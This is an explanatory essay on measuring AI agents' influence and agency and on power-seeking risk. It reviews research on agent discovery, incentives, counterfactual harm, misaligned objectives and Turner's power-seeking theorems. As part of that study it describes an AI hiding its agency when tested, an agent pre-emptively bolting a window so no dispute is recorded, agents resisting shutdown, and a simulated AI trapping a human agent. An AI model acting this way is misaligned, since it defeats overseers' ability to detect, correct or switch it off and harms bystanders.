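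"Benevolence" is too generous a term for A's behavior in the room, because A keeps the valve at 22 only because U likes 22, and the other tenant's comfort is a coincidence. If U moves out and the next tenant wants 16 degrees, the utility of the bystander who likes 22 falls from 1 to 0. The guaranteed value was already 0, and POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.50 only because the window has no effect when the valve is at 16.

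## When influence is evidence of agency and of preferences

Influence alone is weak evidence that an agent was at work, and weaker evidence of what that agent wanted. A landslide has no goals, but it can close a road, dam a river and change what everyone in a valley can do for years. Its exercised influence is large compared with a baseline in which the slope held. If an engineer had brought down the same slope on purpose, the distance from that baseline would be the same.

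MacDermott and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness, meaning that a system acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. They divide it into eight dimensions. A system needs options to choose between, and it needs influence, meaning that its choice has consequences. Four dimensions describe adaptation: how fast the system adjusts to a change, how effectively it adjusts, how many kinds of environmental change it can handle, and how many changes of goal it can handle. The last two are coherence, or how steadily it pursues a long-term goal, and self-preservation. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. For example, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options.

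They consider adaptation the most important. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler to make the grass green, and if the grass stopped needing water, he would probably stop watering it. The landslide, by contrast, would have come down the same way if there had been no road at the bottom.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it is not an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider and water got past. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this test, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

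Their smallest example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other one. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will learn to choose left. It will also choose left if the ice becomes so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

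To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the first variable's value is determined. In the heated room, suppose that A sets the valve for U, who likes 22 degrees best, and that the window stays shut. The ordinary variables are the valve setting, the temperature and U's comfort. Their mechanisms are A's policy, the way the heating responds to the valve, and U's tastes. Opening a door for an hour changes the temperature on one day but changes no mechanism. Rewiring the valve permanently changes the way the heating responds to it, so A has a chance to find out and adjust.

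An experimenter could then try four things.

| Change to the room | What A does if it heats the room for U's comfort |
|---|---|
| Rewire the valve so that 22 produces 16 degrees and 16 produces 22 | Moves the valve to 16 |
| Replace U with a tenant who likes 18 best | Moves the valve to 18 |
| Make U's comfort independent of the temperature, then rewire the valve | Leaves the valve at 22 |
| Disconnect the valve from the heating, then replace U | Leaves the valve at 22 |

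A's response to the rewiring shows that A cares where the temperature ends up. But that response disappears once the temperature no longer affects U's comfort, so the temperature was only a means. A's response to U's tastes doesn't depend on U's comfort affecting anything else, since it affects nothing else in the model. This response disappears only when the valve no longer does anything. Kenton and colleagues call this second kind of dependence terminal, and their algorithm uses it to label the parts of the system. A variable whose mechanism responds in this way is a decision, and the variable it responds to is something an agent values for its own sake.

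The same experiments can show whom A serves. The algorithm varies one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed, including B's habits with the window. If A changes its settings when U's tastes change but not when only B's tastes do, then A serves U and not B.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct structure under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent does as well as it can by its own goals after any change the experimenter makes. Agents must also not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Otherwise, A might adjust a disconnected valve and appear to respond to something. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. With weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds decisions, but it may also label non-decisions as decisions.

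The guarantee is easiest to use in a simulation, where experiments are simple to run. Outside a simulation, nobody can edit a tenant's tastes. Another problem is that an AI system with a reason to look harmless could notice the rewiring and behave as before. The guarantee would cover such a system only if the model included whatever it stood to gain by hiding.

A thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat goes on switching it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. The training process would have produced another policy in another environment,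 while the finished policy usually cannot adapt. (This sense of "agent" is narrower than "anything that selects actions", which includes thermostats.)

A language model in charge of the valve is harder to classify. Its weights are also frozen, but it can learn from its prompt, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. If it reads in the prompt that the valve now works backwards, it may well change the setting at once. It would then pass the test on its own, without its training process.

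### Bits of optimisation

When nobody can run such experiments, an observer has to judge from results. One approach is to measure how far up somebody's preferences the outcome lies. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, reviews several ways to do it and begins with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the negative logarithm:

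OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of possible outcomes)

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes is worth −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, the same as reaching the best of four temperatures. The figures for the two versions of B follow.

| Temperature | Bits if B likes 18 best | Bits if B likes 22 best |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 22 | 0 | 2 |

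Every outcome ranks first in some preference ordering. A landslide, for example, scores highly under an ordering that ranks outcomes higher when more rocks end up at the bottom of the valley. A high score is therefore evidence of a goal only if the observer had a reason to consider that goal before seeing the outcome.

The score also doesn't show who produced the outcome. When A's controller holds the room at 22 degrees, tenant B, who likes 22, scores 2 bits without doing anything. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel replace the count with a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did not act. The score is then −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least this well. Under the controller, the room would be at 22 whatever B did, so that probability is 1 and B scores zero. The score now depends on the choice of baseline, which causes familiar problems. For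 example, if A's baseline is a room that is always at 18 degrees, the default probability of reaching 22 is zero and A's score is infinite.

An agent can also get bits by luck. An action's score is the average score of the outcomes it may lead to. Suppose a broken valve produces the four temperatures equally often whatever A does, and that this is also the default. For the tenant who likes 22, the average score of any setting is (0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 bits. A formula in the comments on the post subtracts a second average, which reduces this figure to zero.

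MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were most concerned about the difficulty of including the strength of preferences. An ordering of three outcomes doesn't show whether the second best is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. A utility function does, but it has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to all of B's utilities, or doubling them, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it shouldn't change the score.

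They tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then taking the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. If the default makes the four temperatures equally likely, half of the expected utility for the tenant who likes 18 comes from 18 degrees itself, so reaching it scores 1 bit. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 lowers the share to about a quarter and nearly doubles the score, to almost 2 bits, even though that outcome has no chance of happening.

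They also considered a method by John Wentworth that translates a utility function into a probability distribution. They found that one action's advantage over another in bits equals its advantage in expected utility, so multiplying B's utilities by ten gives ten times as many bits.

Readers raised a more basic objection in the comments. If one button brings about the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing either is equally easy, but the scores differ enormously. A taco is also much harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, so much of the score depends on the surroundings. A default distribution can account for this, but one commenter argued that choosing the right default is then the whole problem. Another worried that an observer who could predict everything would never be surprised, and so would never measure any optimisation.

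### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) starts from behaviour instead of outcomes. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much assuming that an agent pursues a goal helps to predict what the agent does.

Take a candidate utility function u and imagine agents that pursue it with different amounts of care. The policy of such an agent is as random as it can be for the expected utility it achieves, which for a single decision gives

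π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[u | a, s])

With β = 0 the agent picks actions at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best one. The score of the actual policy π is then

MEG_u(π) = max_β E_π[log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/|A|)]

where |A| is the number of actions. The first term measures how well the best-fitting of these imagined agents predicts the real one. The second does the same for a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

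Suppose the valve is at 22 and B, who likes 18 best, opens the window on 90% of days. Opening it brings the room to 20, worth 0.5, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Some β gives exactly these frequencies, so the score is

0.9 × log₂0.9 + 0.1 × log₂0.1 + 1 = 0.53 bits

The score would be 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, if B opened the window every day, and zero if B decided by tossing a coin.

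This measure avoids the problem with units. Multiplying u by ten divides the best β by ten and leaves the score unchanged. A constant added to u cancels out, and an impossible disaster has no effect because it never enters the expected utilities.

The paper shows that an agent scores zero for any goal variable it cannot affect. When the controller holds the room at 22, the expected utility of the temperature is the same whether the window is open or shut, for every u. The exponent is then the same for both actions, so π_β gives each a probability of ½ for every β, and the two logarithms cancel. B therefore scores zero for temperature whatever it does, even if it opens the window at eight o'clock every morning. B might score above zero for fresh air, if the window still provides that.

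A high score also has limits as evidence. If A always sets the valve to 22, it scores 2 bits for the goal of keeping U at 22. If B also likes 22 best, A scores the same 2 bits for the goal of keeping B comfortable, although A doesn't work for B. Observation can't distinguish these explanations while the tenants agree. Kenton and colleagues make a similar criticism of an older definition, in which a system is an agent if supposing a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that a single yes-or-no decision is already too short to compress.

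### When behaviour stops showing what somebody wants

B can have preferences and still score zero. MacDermott and colleagues note that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency over the lawn in their model, though he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, the tenant still likes 18 degrees after the controller cancels the window's effect, but that preference is no longer connected to anything B does with the window.

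Suppose an observer initially thinks B is equally likely to be the tenant who likes 18 or the one who likes 22. The valve is at 22, the window works, and each tenant picks the position that suits them better on 90% of days. The tenant who likes 18 then opens the window on 90% of days, and the one who likes 22 opens it on 10%. Seeing the window open once shifts the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the tenant who likes 18. Each day's window position provides 0.53 bits of information about B's tastes. Under the controller, neither tenant has a temperature-related reason to prefer one position, so both are equally likely to open the window and the odds stay even.

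An observer who doesn't realise this can be badly wrong about B's preferences. Suppose that B, who likes 18 degrees, tries the window a few times under the controller, finds that it makes no difference and gives up. The window then stays shut for five days. An observer who still interprets the shut window as they did before the controller multiplies the odds by 9 each day and concludes, at 59,049 to 1, that B likes 22 degrees. Similarly, an AI system that learned what people want by watching them could take away someone's influence and then interpret their inaction as contentment.

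The evidence lasts as long as B believes that the window works, since people act on what they think their actions do. B's complaints are also evidence, as long as B sees some point in complaining. Influence alone does not make behaviour informative. With the valve at 18, the tenant who likes 22 can choose between 18 and 16 degrees and has 1 bit of capacity, but values both outcomes at zero, so the tenant's use of the window shows nothing about the wish for 22.

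Sometimes there is no behaviour to watch, only its results. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that when a robot arrives somewhere, people have usually been arranging the place to suit themselves for a long time. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that they have been walking around it. The method considers every course of events that could have led to the present state and adds up their probabilities for each candidate utility function:

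P(state | u) = Σ P(past course of events | u), over all those that end in this state

Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each u. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others in a side-effects penalty, and this inference could supply part of those weights before anyone gives the robot feedback.

The state of an environment is evidence of people's preferences only where they could have made it different. A vase on a shelf that nobody could reach would be intact whether or not people treasured it. In a shared environment, the state also reflects some people's preferences more than others'. If U has controlled the valve for years and B has had a window that doesn't work, a room at 22 degrees is good evidence of U's preferences and no evidence of B's. A newly installed system that treated the room's temperature as evidence of what "the tenants" want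 would adopt U's preferences and apply them to both.

### Means and side effects

Even an agent with complete control over something may not care about it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of dirty gym clothes, a side effect of some kinds of exercise. Somebody who goes to the gym reliably and foreseeably dirties their clothes, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that they wanted dirty clothes.

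Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, make the distinction precise for an agent that takes a single decision. An earlier definition covered anything the agent would benefit from controlling, even if it couldn't. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. Carey and colleagues require the agent to be able to affect the variable through its own decision. There is a control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision d for which

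E[𝒰_{X_d}] ≠ E[𝒰]

Here 𝒰 is the agent's total utility, and 𝒰_{X_d} is what that utility would be if X took the value it would have had under d, with the decision unchanged. The two sides differ only if the decision affects utility through X.

In a causal diagram, an agent can have a control incentive on X only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to X and on to its utility. Where such a chain exists, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive" and applies it to a content recommender. If the recommender's reward depends on clicks and clicks depend on the user's opinions, then changing those opinions is a means to more clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a chain from its decision to its utility.

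Suppose A's utility is U's comfort, and U prefers a temperature of 22 while B prefers 18. A path leads from the valve through the temperature to U's comfort, so A has a control incentive on the temperature. The temperature also determines B's comfort, but if B can do nothing about it, no arrow leads from B's comfort back to U. B's discomfort is then a side effect that A causes every day without having a reason to.

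A working window can change this. Suppose B opens it whenever the heat becomes uncomfortable. With the valve at 22, B opens the window, the room settles at 20 and U gets 0.5. If B had instead felt as comfortable as when the valve is at 18, B would have left the window shut and U would have got 1. The two sides of the formula now differ, so A has a control incentive on B's comfort. A would gain just as much if B stopped noticing the heat, so this incentive isn't kindness.

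The 2025 version of Carey and colleagues' work adds impact incentives, which cover the effects an optimal agent has on a variable, whether they serve its goal or are side effects. B's discomfort is such an effect even when B has no window. Control incentives are useful for inferring A's goals from what it does, but predicting what will happen to B requires impact incentives as well.

A system can still influence something after its reason to do so has been removed. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a recommender redesigned to plan tomorrow's posts without considering how today's will change the user's opinions. The system puts less effort into changing opinions to get clicks, but the diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the opinions, so it may change them by accident. In the room example, B could be too hot all winter even if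 a designer had checked that A has no control incentive on B's comfort.

The adaptation test also separates means from side effects. We could give B a fan that makes 22 degrees pleasant, while holding B's use of the window fixed. If A's settings don't change, B's discomfort was not part of A's reason for choosing them. Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test to distinguish goal-directed influence from incidental influence.

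### Plasticity

An agent that adapts must itself be open to influence. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this openness, which they call plasticity, as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions. They build on directed information, which counts only influence that runs forward in time. If each action A_i comes just before the observation O_i, the plasticity over n steps is

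Σ_i I(O_1,…,O_{i−1} ; A_i | A_1,…,A_{i−1})

Each term measures how much the earlier observations help to predict the next action once the earlier actions are known. A system that always does the same thing or follows a fixed schedule has zero plasticity. Applying the same construction from actions to observations gives empowerment. For a particular agent in a particular environment, this is effective empowerment, not capacity.

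Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The proof is short. An agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into an observation, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns either into the other. They illustrate this with a poker game in which each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is exactly Bob's empowerment. A player with more chips can place more bets and so has more scope to influence the other.

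The result depends on what each side observes. When the controller cancels the effect of B's window, A responds to B by turning the valve up each time B opens the window. But B feels only the temperature, which never changes, so B observes no effect from opening the window and has zero empowerment. If B could see the valve move, B would have up to 1 bit a day of influence over it, but that influence would not help anyone cool the room.

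Their second result limits how much plasticity and empowerment an agent can have together. Over the same n steps,

plasticity + empowerment ≤ n × log₂(the smaller of the number of actions and the number of observations)

This follows from a conservation law. The total information that actions and observations carry about each other is the sum of the information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing from observations to actions. That total cannot exceed the information in either sequence.

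Suppose B opens or closes a window each morning and sees each evening whether a lamp is on. B's plasticity and empowerment then add up to at most 1 bit a day. If the lamp comes on at random and B opens the window only on mornings after it was lit, B has nearly 1 bit a day of plasticity and no empowerment. If B tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open the window, and the lamp comes on only when the window is open, B has 1 bit a day of empowerment and no plasticity. If the lamp copies the window and B copies the lamp, everything after the first day is predictable, so B gains no more plasticity or empowerment.

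The limit applies within a single period, so an agent can learn in one period and take control in another. It also applies to how much information actually flows, not how much could flow, so high plasticity doesn't prove that a system is harmless.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. This requirement is much weaker than the adaptation test, and influence in both directions is not evidence of a goal. A thermostat in changeable weather meets the requirement, because the temperature affects the switch and the switch affects the temperature. A landslide might meet it too, because its path depends on the ground and changes the ground below.

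Their requirement is stricter in one respect. In a deterministic environment, an agent's past actions fully determine its observations, so the observations give it no new information and its plasticity is zero. This holds for every agent, even an A that switches to the right setting as soon as someone rewires the valve. Combining the ordinary room and the rewired one in a set still leaves A's plasticity at zero, because the definition considers each environment separately and takes the maximum. If a coin toss decides which room A gets, the environment is no longer deterministic, and A's first observation can influence all of its later settings.

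*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) follows this up with preliminary work on agents that maximise plasticity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here the immediate reward is the information that the next state carries about the agent's next action. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a single solution, that repeated calculation will find it, and that the search for an optimal policy can ignore policies that choose actions at random.

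In a test world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. It always took one action in the first state and the other in the second, so its empowerment was zero for the same reason that A's is zero when A sets the valve to 22 every day. The agent could still have controlled what happened next from one of the two states. The policy with the most empowerment chose at random in both states.

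In another test, the agent could choose between two rooms, one where its moves worked as intended and one where every move led to a random square. It headed for the random room, where there was more to react to. These worlds had at most 35 states, and Lucas and Precup acknowledge that the quantity their equation maximises differs slightly from the total that Abel and colleagues define.

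## Why influence is dangerous when others reject the changes

A change that A makes is dangerous to B when B would be better off without it and can't stop it. Saying so precisely requires B's utility function u_B. A's policy π_A makes a rejected change for B if

E[u_B | π_A] < E[u_B | baseline]

The difference between the two sides is B's loss. B can respond in both cases, so the left side includes any relief B gets from opening the window.

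When A moves from 18 to 22 with the window shut, the tenant who likes 18 best rejects the change and loses 1, while the tenant who likes 22 best gains 1. A's influence is the same in both cases.

The same holds in any environment. If A's policy changes the probabilities of later states at all, it lowers the expected value of some utility function and raises the expected value of the same function with its sign reversed. For any change A makes, somebody could therefore reject it and somebody else could welcome it, so a measure of influence alone can't distinguish harm from benefit.

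An agent's influence limits how much others can lose, because total variation distance caps the change in expected utility. An agent that can barely shift the distribution over outcomes can do little harm in a single period, whatever its goals. But if the agent can shift the distribution completely, B could lose everything B values, and how much B loses then depends on the agent's goals and on what B can do to resist.

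### Counterfactual harm

A change can make someone worse off on some days without lowering their average. For example, a faulty boiler might leave the room at 18 degrees on half of all days and at 22 on the rest, until A replaces this with a steady 20. The tenant who likes 18 best averages 0.5 both before and after, so A's change doesn't count as rejected. But on the days when the room would have been at 18, this tenant now gets 0.5 instead of 1.

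Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the losses separately from the gains. They start from a widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. For an action a in circumstances x with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is a default action and y* is an outcome that might have followed it. The maximum keeps only the cases where the default would have turned out better. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. In the boiler case, harm and benefit are both 0.25.

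U is the utility of the person affected. The agent may pursue any goal and need not know what that person wants, so the definition applies to bystanders as well as users.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if a treatment's effect doesn't depend on whether the patient would have recovered without it.

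| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive with either treatment, so an agent that maximises expected survival has no reason to prefer one. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues report that doctors favour the first. An agent can share this preference if it maximises U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm, and λ is how much extra weight the agent gives to harm.

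A clinical trial can't measure the last row of the table, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. The survival rates alone are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. The harm is 0 if all 20 patients who die after treatment would have died anyway, and 0.2 if all 20 would have lived untreated. Calculating it requires a causal model of how the treatment works, although Richens and colleagues also derive upper bounds for when the model is unknown.

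They applied the measure to doses of the drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the largest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, lowering the dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by 2%.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses this trade. If the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels her investment instead, because its objective treats losses from the market the same as losses it causes. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

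Richens and colleagues also prove that for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the agent's best policy needlessly harmful. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less harm. The proof assumes that the person's preferences depend enough on outcomes, and it doesn't show that such a change is likely.

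Harm, like any measure of exercised influence, depends on the baseline. Suppose U would have turned the valve to 22 by hand if A hadn't. B would have been just as hot, so A caused no harm relative to a baseline where A does nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, which can lead to a different conclusion when the result doesn't depend on the agent's action. It also uses a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues reply that a version of their measure that follows particular causal paths handles the hard cases, and that the rival definition is practical only for simple models.

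### What an objective leaves out

Greater influence matters more when capable agents tend to change things their goals do not mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which they do.

In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only J of them, with J < L. More of any attribute is better for the human, and more of any included attribute raises the robot's objective. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once the limit is reached, raising one means lowering another. The robot continues until its objective is as high as possible.

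If this process settles down, every attribute the robot's objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot could have traded any remaining amount for a little more of one the objective includes.

The main theorem, on how bad this is for the human, applies when, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last but requires at least as many resources. Then, for any level u, however low, the human ends up at or below u if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

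The proof starts from the state that the robot likes best among all those worth at least u to the human. From there, the robot can slightly lower an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. It prefers the result, so its favourite state overall must be worth less than u to the human.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers want a high sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0.

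| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

A weak optimiser that stopped midway would have given the designers the best result available, but a stronger one with the same objective leaves them worse off than before it started. Testing a weak version could therefore make a stronger one seem safer than it is.

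Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one person who fails to state everything they want, but their proof doesn't require the utility to belong to one person. Suppose one boiler heats U's room and B's room next door, and each degree added to one room lowers the other by a degree. If A's objective rises with every degree in U's room, A sends all of the heat there. Even if A's objective describes U's wishes perfectly, it still omits an attribute, B's warmth.

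The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that more is always better. If U's comfort peaks at 22 degrees, A stops there and B gets the remaining heat. The other strong assumption is that everything competes for the same resources. B may value quiet, and A can heat U's room without making noise. The theorem is a good guide to objectives without a ceiling, such as revenue, in settings where resources are scarce.

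Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any gain for the robot is a gain for the human. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of attributes is long and unknown, which was also the problem for impact penalties.

In the other remedy, the human keeps updating the objective. If the robot might waste resources, the human's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, the human can keep directing it to the attributes that matter most at the moment, and each short step brings an improvement. The robot must not change the world faster than the human can react, and it must not interfere with the updates. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

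B can't use the second remedy, updating the objective, because U sends the updates. This remedy protects bystanders like B only if they can send corrections too, or if U chooses to send corrections for them.

### Unrelated goals, same means

Agents can also come into conflict when their goals don't oppose each other. Suppose A wants to keep the room at 22 for U, while B wants fresh air and doesn't care about the temperature. A does better with the window shut, but B needs it open.

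Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulated such conflicts in small mazes. One agent stands for a human and the other for an AI system. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many random goals in a fixed environment. Harris then freezes those policies, and the AI agent learns its best policy against each one. The two agents' goals are statistically independent. Finally, Harris computes each agent's POWER, its average value over the possible goals, for every pair of positions.

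In a maze of 31 cells, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even when the agents could pass through each other. With short planning horizons, the human agent had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was in a dead end.

Harris then stopped the agents from sharing a cell. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so both had a reason to keep apart, and their interests conflicted less. The conflict grew for far-sighted agents. The AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The advantage of trapping the human agent appeared abruptly as the planning horizon grew, which surprised Harris.

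Two features of the set-up make conflict more likely. The human agent's policies are frozen, so it can't adapt to the AI agent. And although the two agents' goals are numerically independent, each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever one moves, the other faces a new set of rewards. People who want different things in different places have less reason to interfere with each other. Harris calls the evidence anecdotal and reports only a handful of several hundred experiments. The reported experiments show that unrelated goals can produce competition, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

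### Undoing a change

People tolerate a lot of influence from others because they can reverse much of it. With the valve at 22, the tenant who prefers 18 can open the window and bring the room to 20, which reduces the loss compared with the baseline from 1 to 0.5.

This protection depends on A's limits. The valve in the ordinary room goes no higher than 22, so A can't hold that temperature with the window open. With a stronger heater it could, and the tenant's loss would return to 1. A's goal and preferred temperature are the same in both cases, and the extra capacity makes a difference only because B resists.

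A capable agent can also act before anyone objects. If A can predict that B will open the window, A may bolt it shut first. A record of the room's temperature would show a steady 22 degrees and no sign of a dispute. Preventing B's response does more damage when that response is also how others learn that something is wrong, as with the updates in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### Whether optimal agents seek power

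The bolted window illustrates a more general worry that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gain control. Turner and colleagues' theorems are the best-known formal support for this worry.

Suppose A can accept being switched off, which leaves the room at 16 degrees for good, or stay on and choose 18, 20 or 22. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four temperatures in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on 16 degrees in six of those assignments, and A does better by staying on in the other 18 assignments.

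Turner and colleagues extend this argument to Markov decision processes, where one agent acts over many steps. The condition is much the same as in their comparison of POWER. One action's possible futures must include a relabelled copy of the other's. The first action is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second, which is why they say optimal policies tend to seek power.

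The theorems concern a single agent, but in the room A's gain can come at B's expense. If B opens the window at random on half of all days, A can raise its POWER from 0.70 to 0.80 by bolting the window shut. Bolting never leaves A worse off if A's goal concerns only the temperature, and it leaves A strictly better off if that goal ranks 18, 20 or 22 highest. But B can no longer use the window, and with the valve at 18, B's POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

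It takes a long argument to get from this to a catastrophe, and Tarsney (2025) sets out its premises in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The first is that most possible goals give an agent a default tendency to seek power. The second is that it is hard to be confident, before an AI system is deployed, that training has removed this tendency. The third is that a superhuman AI system that values power is catastrophically dangerous, whether because of how it gains power, what it does with it, or the loss of human control itself.

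The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the first premise. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he criticises the formal results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Tarsney describes the 2024 objections as negative, in that they find a lack of support for the claim but don't try to prove it false.

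The most damaging objection is that the count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. If designers train A to switch off when told to, the six rearrangements that favour 16 may be much more likely than the other 18. Oberman calls this reliance on a distribution over goals the known weak point of the theorems.

In forum comments shown on Elstner's page, the theorems' author replies that the theorems are about training. For a given training process, most of the utility functions that someone might train on would produce an agent that keeps a wide range of states within reach. This makes the result more relevant to machine learning, but it still assumes a random choice, now of what to train on, and designers don't make that choice at random either.

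Tarsney adds two limitations. The theorems assume that an agent maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards, and they make substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model divides the world into regions and has fixed rules for how resources in each one grow.

He still thinks the basic idea is partly true and tries to state it with fewer assumptions. His agent faces a finite decision tree and has some utility function over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance about its goals, he uses probability distributions that treat all outcomes alike and rule out no utility function in advance. He finds that power, under several definitions, is useful for most goals, to different degrees.

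He also proves that this often predicts little. Neither power nor anything else that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. For example, neither can rank B's options with the valve at 18 against B's options with the valve at 22, so an observer who doesn't know B's tastes can't say which B would choose.

The prediction is better for an agent that has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the extreme case, an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other option, whatever the agent wants, so the observer needs to know almost nothing about the agent's goals to make the prediction. Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because he is unsure whether removing unwanted tendencies will be hard.

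The theorems are therefore weak evidence about the ordinary choices of a system whose designers shaped its goals, but stronger evidence about rare choices that would put nearly everything within its reach. They also matter more for actions that can't be reversed, since a patient agent gains very little POWER from a move it can undo in one step.

### What current agents have done

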